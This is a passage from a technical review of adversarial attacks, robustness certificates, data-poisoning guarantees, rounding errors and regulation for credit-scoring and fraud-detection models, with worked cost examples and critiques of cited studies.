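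expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed at default.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, measures all of these for a small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, trained on credit-default data. The attacks could move each feature by 0.05. Because Baviskar standardised the features, this means 0.05 standard deviations, or 2,000 dollars for an income with a standard deviation of 40,000. The results were:

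| Test data | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error | Expected loss | Average of worst 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.045 | 15,071 | 53,814 |
| FGSM | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.065 | 15,833 | 54,029 |
| PGD | 0.658 | 0.743 | 0.081 | 15,841 | 54,192 |

Expected loss rose by about 5 per cent, but the average of the worst losses rose by only 0.7 per cent. Neither figure is likely to measure money a lender would actually lose. Altering the test data cannot change which borrowers default, so the increase probably comes from the model's predictions. The attack raises the predicted risk of good borrowers and lowers that of bad ones, so the average prediction can rise if most borrowers repay. In line with this, Baviskar reports that predictions in the highest-risk groups exceeded actual default rates under attack. A real applicant would have no reason to appear riskier,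 so the test is of little use for estimating the cost of fraud.

After adversarial training, AUC rose to 0.743 on clean data and 0.666 under PGD attack. The attack still lowered AUC by 0.077, the same amount as before training. Training recovered only about a tenth of the AUC originally lost to the attack, though Baviskar calls the recovery substantial. The gain on clean data is consistent with regularisation. Calibration improved much more, with error under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03. Baviskar also reports lower expected losses under attack but gives no figures.

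Baviskar also claims that the model's explanations often shift before AUC falls, so a shift could serve as an early warning. The study measures this shift by the similarity between the SHAP values of an original application and those of its altered version. It gives no similarity figures, and AUC had already fallen to about 0.712 at the smallest budget reported, 0.01.

Explanations would also appear to shift first for a mathematical reason. SHAP values change whenever a feature the model uses changes, while AUC changes only when the ranking does. Suppose every applicant made the alteration in the earlier scorecard example, raising income by 0.05 and lowering the debt ratio and card utilisation by the same amount. Every score would rise by 0.175, so the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But the similarity between the refused applicant's SHAP values before and after the alteration, which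 is 1 for identical explanations, would fall to 0.87. A live warning system would face a further obstacle, because the lender would have no original application to compare with the altered one.

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and does not give the name or size of its credit dataset. It mentions fraud detection but reports no separate results for it. One bibliography entry has a placeholder instead of a document number. The claim that calibration can deteriorate under attack is plausible, but the figures need replication.

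### The cheapest decision threshold

To choose a threshold, a lender needs to know what each kind of error costs. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, which is the profit lost by refusing a good borrower. Let C_M be the cost of a missed default. If a borrower's true probability of default is p, refusing the loan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F and approving it has an expected cost of p × C_M. Refusing is cheaper when

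(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M, that is, when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a good loan earns 1,000 dollars and a default costs 5,000, the threshold is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7 per cent. Baviskar's formula instead puts C_M, the cost of a default, in the numerator, which gives 83.3 per cent. The lender would then approve a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of default, at an expected cost of 4,000 dollars, compared with 200 for a refusal. The formula would be right for a threshold on the probability of repayment, but Baviskar's model predicts defaults. The study's results may not be affected, because Baviskar's software finds the lowest-cost threshold by trying many values.

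The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a lender has three groups of 100 applicants, each asking for 10,000 dollars, and loses half of the loan in a default. The model is perfectly calibrated until the applicants in group C misstate their incomes:

| Group | True default rate | Prediction before | Prediction after | Decision after | Profit or loss if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
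| A | 2% | 2% | 2% | Approve | $88,000 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | Approve | $40,000 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 12% | Approve | −$80,000 |

Before the misstatements, the lender refuses group C and earns 128,000 dollars. Afterwards it approves everyone and earns 48,000. Group C still has the highest predicted risk, so AUC stays at 0.758. The expected loss on approved loans rises from 60,000 to 210,000 dollars, but the model predicts only 120,000. A lender that noticed the change could lower the threshold to 11 per cent and refuse group C again.

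AUC also gives every loan the same weight, whatever its size. Suppose instead that only one borrower in group C misstates income and will default on a loan of 400,000 dollars. When the prediction for this loan falls from 30 to 12 per cent, AUC drops only from 0.758 to 0.755, but the lender loses 200,000 dollars, more than it earns on groups A and B together.

The same error costs put a price on the defences in TabularBench. These figures are for 1,000 Lending Club applicants, of whom 201 default, calculated from the published recall and accuracy. The last column assumes that every defaulter uses the attack:

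| Network and training | Good loans refused | Defaults missed | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 307 | 60 | $610,000 | $1,230,000 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 357 | 53 | $620,000 | $660,000 |
| RLN, ordinary | 296 | 63 | $610,000 | $1,300,000 |
| RLN, adversarial | 310 | 62 | $620,000 | $680,000 |
| STG, ordinary | 286 | 68 | $630,000 | $750,000 |
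| STG, adversarial | 46 | 166 | $880,000 | $930,000 |
| STG, adversarial, TVAE | 312 | 63 | $630,000 | $640,000 |

Without an attack, adversarial training costs about 12 dollars per applicant for TabTransformer and 7 dollars for RLN. It pays for itself if more than about 2 per cent of defaulters use the attack against TabTransformer, or 1 per cent against RLN. These break-even rates are low, but the simulated attackers knew the whole model and could change income by up to half its range, and few real applicants could do either. The comparison also keeps each network's published decision threshold, which a lender would adjust to its own costs.

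Niewzwaag and colleagues found that default recall dropped after FGSM training. With the same error costs, that drop would be more expensive, at about 35 dollars per applicant for the transformer.

### Computing time for training and certification

A developer pays the computing cost of adversarial training once per model, whereas most certification methods need new work for every applicant. The approximate amounts of work are:

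| Task | Work required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One forward and backward pass per batch |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps | Eleven forward and backward passes per batch |
| Training on interval bounds | One pass per batch with a lower and an upper limit for each unit |
| Certificate for a monotone model | One evaluation per applicant |
| Certificate from random smoothing | About 100,000 evaluations per applicant |
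| Exact certificate for a ReLU network | Up to 2^N cases per applicant, for N units that can switch |

Most of these amounts are small for a credit model. A network of the size Baviskar used, with 30 inputs, needs about 12,000 multiplications per evaluation. On a processor that performs 100 billion multiplications a second, ordinary training with 20 passes through a million loans would take at least 7 seconds, and adversarial training would take about 80 seconds. Smoothing certificates for 10,000 applicants would take about two minutes. Real software is slower, but none of these tasks should be a serious obstacle for a bank.

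The running time of exact certification is less predictable. If a solver used its full limit of 1,000 seconds on each of 1,000 applicants, it would take more than 11 days. Baviskar writes that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many features and rules. This fairly describes exact solvers for large networks, but each certificate for a stump ensemble or monotone model takes milliseconds or less.

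Testing can also take longer than training. Zeng and colleagues attacked several models with a search that uses only the models' outputs. On the Lending Club data, the attack took 18 times as long on XGBoost as on the neural network.

A bank has to repeat this work whenever it replaces the model. BGL BNP Paribas estimated that, without supervision, changes in its data would force it to redesign its system completely every year (Simonetto, 2024, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*). The bank also validates new models partly by hand, so staff time may cost more than computing.

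### Costs and gains across methods

The table brings together the main results for each approach. A minus sign in the third column means that the defended model did worse on clean data:

| Method and source | Data | Change on clean data | Robustness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed adversarial training, transformer (Niewzwaag and colleagues) | Lending Club | Default recall −0.9 points | AUC under salt-and-pepper noise, 0.864 to 0.875 |
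| Adversarial training, TabTransformer (Simonetto and colleagues) | Lending Club | AUC −0.006 | Default recall under attack, 7.9% to 70.3% |
| Adversarial training with TVAE, STG (Simonetto and colleagues) | Lending Club | AUC −0.003 | Default recall under attack, 53.6% to 67.8% |
| Adversarial training, small network (Baviskar) | Unnamed credit data | AUC +0.008 | AUC under attack, 0.658 to 0.666 |
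| Attack propagation, boosted trees (Melo and colleagues) | Private card payments | Partial AUC −4% to −7% | Avoided a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks |
| Robust embeddings, LightGBM (Kireev and colleagues) | IEEE-CIS payments | Accuracy −1.9 points | Accuracy under attack, 53.9% to 78.5% |
| Training with a robustness bound, boosted trees (Andriushchenko and Hein) | Diabetes | Accuracy −4.6 points | Certified accuracy, 38.3% to 64.3% |
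| Training with a fairness bound (Khedr and Shoukry) | German Credit | Accuracy −2.3 points | Certified share, 8.6% to 95.1% |
| Smoothed stumps, adding categories to numbers (Horváth and colleagues) | CREDIT | Balanced accuracy +5.9 points | Certified balanced accuracy at radius 0.50, 39.6% to 62.1% |
| Adversarial training with two budgets, hedging (Schneider and colleagues) | Simulated prices | Mean profit −0.04 | Far-future CVaR, 8.99 to 7.27 |

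The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because some are scores under attack and others are certified, and because the allowed changes range from 0.05 standard deviations per feature to a budget of 10 dollars. The table has no undefended version of the smoothed stumps, so their row shows the benefit of adding categorical features, not the effect of smoothing. The gain for hedging is a lower loss in a changed market, which has no equivalent in the classification results.

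Even results from the same loans and the same network can differ depending on how researchers enforce the data rules. On Lending Club, Zeng and colleagues' undefended network scored 0.306 under attack, almost the same as without an attack, when they ran the search first and then discarded impossible rows. It scored only 0.105 when the search obeyed the rules from the start. On average, the first procedure found about 4 feasible rows that changed the network's decision, compared with 2,832 for the second.

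## What the guarantees leave out

A lender can hold a valid certificate for an application and still make a bad decision on it. The certificate may cover the wrong input changes, or the decision may have been wrong from the start. The economy, the training data or the hardware may also differ from what the proof assumed.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

If an income of 1 on the three-feature scorecard's scale stands for 150,000 dollars, an applicant at (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) earns 90,000 dollars. The applicant's score is 0.40, so the lender can certify the approval up to a radius of 0.114. The recorded income could be wrong by 17,000 dollars, with equally large errors in the other two features, and the lender would still approve. But if a clerk enters the monthly salary of 7,500 dollars as the annual income, the score drops to −0.70 and the lender refuses. The certificate is still correct,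 because this error of 82,500 dollars is outside the box it covers.

The lender can list known mistakes, such as a monthly figure in an annual field, a missing digit, or a blank that the software turns into zero, and run the model once on each to see which change the decision. For those that do, the software can ask the user to confirm implausible entries before it scores the application. Widening the box to include such mistakes works poorly, because the box would then contain most incomes, and a model that is robust over all of them hardly uses income.

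Some changes add new rows instead of altering an existing one. A fraudster who splits a payment of 2,000 dollars into twenty payments of 100 dollars creates twenty new rows, and a certificate for the original payment covers none of them. To cover such a split, the bank would have to define the perturbation set over the whole sequence of payments made with the card.

A lender can also measure how well its perturbation set matches real mistakes. If it checks 500 randomly chosen applications against payslips and bank statements and finds no error outside the set, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of similar applications contain such an error. This works for clerical errors but not for fraud, since fraudsters can change their methods after the audit.

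### Certified decisions that are wrong

A model that refuses every applicant, or approves every one, is perfectly robust but useless to a lender. Ordinary models can also make robust but wrong decisions, though the problem is less visible. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), one network classifies 500,000 physics measurements, each with 28 numerical features. In exact arithmetic, the certifier proves 82.9 per cent of the decisions robust, but only 62.7 per cent of all decisions are both robust and correct, so about a quarter of the certificates apply to wrong answers.

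Certified accuracy excludes these cases, so a lender should report it alongside the share of decisions with a certificate. But the lender can calculate certified accuracy only for loans whose outcome it knows, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, and accept the extra losses.

### Gaming and improvement

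Suppose two refused applicants at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) reapply, each reporting a debt ratio of 0.30. One has paid off debt, an improvement that lowers the real risk of default. The other is gaming the model with a lie that changes only the form. The model receives the same row for both, with a score of 0.05, so it has to give both the same answer.

A model robust over a set that includes this change would have to refuse both applicants, so the honest one could not qualify by reducing the debt ratio to 0.30. Lying about the debt ratio would not affect a score that ignored it, but that score would be wrong about the applicant who paid down debt.

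The conflict remains even if the lender is concerned only about small misstatements. Misstatements of up to 0.05 per feature can add at most 0.175 to the score, so raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.175 would prevent them from getting anyone with a true score of 0 or below approved. But an honest applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) would then have to lower the debt ratio below 0.175 instead of below 0.35, which more than doubles the required reduction.

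Asking for documents avoids much of this conflict. The lender approves scores above 0.175 immediately, refuses scores of 0 or below, and requests proof from everyone in between. An applicant who paid off debt can prove it and get the loan, but one who lied about it cannot. Applicants gain nothing from small misstatements, and the lender spends staff time checking documents instead of refusing good borrowers.

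Documents don't help when an applicant games the score without lying. Someone who owes 4,000 dollars on a card with a 5,000 dollar limit has a utilisation of 80 per cent. If the bank raises the limit to 10,000, utilisation falls to 40 per cent and the score rises by 0.20, although the debt is the same. To find out whether a higher limit itself lowers risk, a lender could raise limits for a random group of customers and compare their default rate with everyone else's. Past records could mislead because banks tend to raise limits for customers they already trust.

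This also limits the certificates that Hossain and colleagues developed for refused applicants. The certificates prove that a change would lead to approval, but not that it would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Credit models under economic stress

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) examines whether credit models are easier to attack when markets are turbulent. The study divides Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move. It classes periods with a VIX below 15 as calm and those with a VIX above 20 as stressed, and leaves out the loans in between.

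Each period has its own boosted tree model, trained with the same settings. Baviskar tested each model on 2,000 loans with a version of projected gradient descent that could move every feature by 0.1:

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the period | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| Default rate in the test | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| AUC, clean | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy, clean | 0.9985 | 0.9970 |
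| Accuracy under attack | 0.5940 | 0.6155 |
| Expected loss per loan, clean | $157 | $162 |
| Expected loss per loan under attack | $491 | $482 |

Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles a model's vulnerability, because the attack lowered AUC by 0.0877 in the stressed period and 0.0446 in the calm one. The other measures do not support this. In the calm period, accuracy fell slightly more (40 points, compared with 38 in the stressed period) and expected loss rose more (213 per cent, compared with 198).

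The clean AUC of 1.0000 is a more serious problem, because even the 0.90 that Niewzwaag and colleagues reported on Lending Club data was suspiciously high. The inputs probably include something recorded after the outcome, such as the amount repaid. Baviskar attributes the score to the high separability of the sampled features and treats it as a clean baseline. If the inputs do reveal the outcome, the attack measures how easily someone can disguise a known outcome, which is a different task from credit scoring.

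The study also reports missed defaults at several thresholds. With half of the loans flagged, the attack raised the share of defaults missed from 0.9 to 2.3 per cent in the calm period and from 1.6 to 5.8 per cent in the stressed one. In a test of this size, that means about 5 more missed defaults in the calm period and 15 more in the stressed one. However, the thresholds cannot have worked as described. One is supposed to flag the riskiest 10 per cent, or 200 loans. About 348 of the calm test loans defaulted, so this threshold would have to miss at least 42 per cent of defaults, but the study reports 2.9 per cent.

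Even with sound data, this design could not isolate the effect of stress. The stressed model was trained on about 40 per cent fewer loans, which could also make it more fragile. The attack relied on slopes estimated from steps of 0.0001. These estimates are zero almost everywhere on a tree model, so the attack could miss many failures, and more in one model than in the other. A stronger test would train several models on equally large samples from each period, remove inputs recorded after the loan decision, and use an exact solver for the trees.

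Certificates for single applications do not protect a lender in a recession. Suppose a lender certifies the approval of 100 applicants, each with a 12 per cent risk of default. With the earlier figures of 1,000 dollars earned on a good loan and 5,000 lost on a default, the lender expects to earn 28,000 dollars. If rising unemployment then increases each applicant's risk to 20 per cent without changing their data, the lender expects to lose 20,000 dollars. Every certificate remains valid because no decision has changed, but the lender should now refuse these applicants.

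The relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed, and local robustness concerns only the inputs. The coverage theorem for hedging models applies to changing distributions, but only under assumptions about how fast they change. For a credit model, the practical remedies are to test it on loans from a later period than the training data, compare predicted with actual defaults every month, and recalibrate the model when they diverge.

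### Altered training data

The certificates described so far assume that the trained model is fixed. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the model itself by altering its training data. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that flip labels in fraud data, distort features used in forecasting, or insert records that shift a credit model's decisions a little at each retraining. For example, a fraudster might use one type of device to make many payments too small for the cardholders to notice. The bank records them as legitimate, and the next model learns to classify payments from that type of device as legitimate.

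*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) proves limits on how much changes to the training data can affect a model. The method replaces each uncertain value in the data with a range and works out the range of every model parameter after each training step. Suppose the scorecard trains on the applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30), who defaulted, and their true income could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on income moves from 2 to somewhere between 1.978 and 1.985. The next step starts from that range.

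Simple interval arithmetic makes these ranges grow so quickly that training can diverge. In the paper's small example, it puts a network's output between −4 and 2, while the true range is −4 to 0. Lorenz and colleagues therefore calculate each training step exactly, with a solver that handles products of two unknowns, such as an uncertain weight times an uncertain input. The solver runs twice per parameter to find its lowest and highest possible values. After training, the method certifies a new case if every model within the final ranges gives it the same answer.

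This proof involves no probability. It assumes known starting weights. It also assumes a fixed number of training rows, so it covers altered records but not added ones, such as the fraudster's small payments.

The experiments used small datasets, none of them financial. On an artificial dataset with two features and 100 training points, certified accuracy was 81.4 per cent at a radius of 0.01, compared with 71.5 and 69.0 per cent for two earlier methods. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, it was 95 per cent without alterations, 94 per cent at a radius of 0.001 and 51 per cent at 0.01.

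The most relevant experiment for lenders used a health survey of 714 older adults, where the model predicted how often each person saw a doctor. Lorenz and colleagues asked what could happen if earlier respondents had overstated their mental health by one grade, much as borrowers might overstate income. The percentages correspond to these counts out of 71 test cases:

| Possible errors in the training data | Predictions certified | Certified and correct |
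|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 40 |
| Missing mental health answers | 70 | 40 |
| Any missing answers | 68 | 38 |
| Overstated mental health | 65 | 36 |

Overstatement in the training data could therefore affect at most six predictions. The model performed poorly, and 29 of the 65 certified predictions in the last row were wrong.

The method is still far too slow for most financial models. One pass through the 100 training points took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. The small credit network in Baviskar's earlier study has thousands of parameters.

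*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the paper treats the model's parameters as a system that moves randomly from step to step. The parameters are "safe" if the model's accuracy stays above a chosen level. The aim is to prove that, for any alteration of the data up to a certain size, training ends with safe parameters with probability at least ρ.

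The proof uses a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each set of parameters at each step. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B is at most 1 − ρ at the start of training.
- B is at least 1 for any unsafe parameters at the end.
- The expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, whatever the allowed alteration.

With ρ = 0.95, B starts at 0.05 or less, so its average across training runs is also at most 0.05 at the end. If B is never negative, at most 5 per cent of runs can end with unsafe parameters, since a larger share would push the average above 0.05.

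Taheri and Zamani represent B with a neural network and check the conditions on samples, so the result also comes with a stated confidence level. They tested the method on the standard small-image datasets MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not on financial data. They describe it as independent of the type of model and attack.

The guarantee covers the model's overall accuracy, whereas MIBP-Cert certifies individual predictions. An attack that made a credit model approve one small group of bad borrowers might barely affect accuracy, and the guarantee would still hold. A lender could reduce this risk by defining the safe region in terms of default recall within each important group. It can also keep signed copies of its training data and compare each new model with the last one on a fixed set of verified loans. These controls work for models of any size, though they do not amount to a proof.

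### Rounding on real hardware

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A common format, float32, stores about seven significant digits, so near one million the numbers it can represent are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds 1,000,000 to a score of 0.03 and later subtracts it, the result is 0. If approval requires a score above 0, the network then refuses an applicant whose approval the verifier had proved.

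Murray looked for such failures in image networks using a certifier that is itself formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic. The search collected 30 false certificates for each of three networks in float32. In each case, the certifier had proved an input robust, but the network running on rounded numbers gave a nearby input a different answer. How near depended on the precision:

| Format | Distances at which certificates failed |
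|---|---|
| float16 | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| float64 | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

On the income scale that ends at 150,000 dollars, the largest distance would be about 1,350 dollars in float16 but only 30 cents in float32. These distances come from image networks, so they indicate only the rough size of the problem for a credit model. On the same three networks, Murray found no failures among ordinary test images at the much larger radii researchers normally use.

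Murray deliberately altered the weights of an MNIST network, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next. This leaves the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray's search proved 24 of those certificates false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on a set of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10. A bank that buys a model from an outside supplier can't rule out such weights by testing accuracy alone.

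To account for rounding error, Murray calculates a limit on it over the whole perturbation set and subtracts that limit from the margin before issuing a certificate. On the physics data, this lowered certified accuracy in float32 from 62.7 to 59.1 per cent, or to 62.0 per cent with extra measurements in float64. Each check took 4 to 14 milliseconds. In float64, the safer check certified exactly the same inputs as the one that ignored rounding, while in float16 it certified nothing. A lender with a small network can therefore run the network in float64 and lose almost no certified accuracy. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

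### What regulators require

No current EU or US rule requires a numerical robustness certificate for credit models. The closest is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but it exempts fraud detection and does not mention hedging. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

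Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and providers must take suitable measures against altered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't specify a perturbation set, radius or minimum certified accuracy. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could use a certificate as evidence of robustness, but would still have to deal with the other risks the article covers.

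The main US guidance on bank models used to be a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers statistical models and AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so it applies to the credit and fraud models discussed here. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

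The guidance recommends testing models on new data and later periods, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring performance as conditions change. It also recommends validating models from outside suppliers, even though a bank may not receive the code. Without the code, the bank could not use certificates based on a model's internal structure, but it could still use randomized smoothing.

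The guidance does not call for a numerical certificate, and it sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use AI.

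CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* is consistent with this approach. Unnamed sources said in June that examiners were asking banks detailed questions about AI in lending, including human oversight and suppliers, but were not yet prescribing how banks should use it.

The OCC (2026) has since published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and fraud detection. Its 16 components include testing, cybersecurity and performance monitoring, but not formal verification.

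The US Treasury's 2026 framework for financial services adapts a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, it contains a questionnaire about a firm's use of AI, along with 230 control objectives that firms can apply according to how far they have adopted AI. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the Treasury partnership describing the framework as industry-led, with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions. Such a framework can encourage robustness testing, but it does not legally require firms to obtain a certificate.

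The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to the methods in the earlier sections. It explains how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. The standard is voluntary and does not set a radius or pass mark for credit models, so a lender that follows it still has to decide which input changes matter and how much certified accuracy is enough. A lender that uses boosted trees would also have to adapt the standard, because it covers only neural networks.
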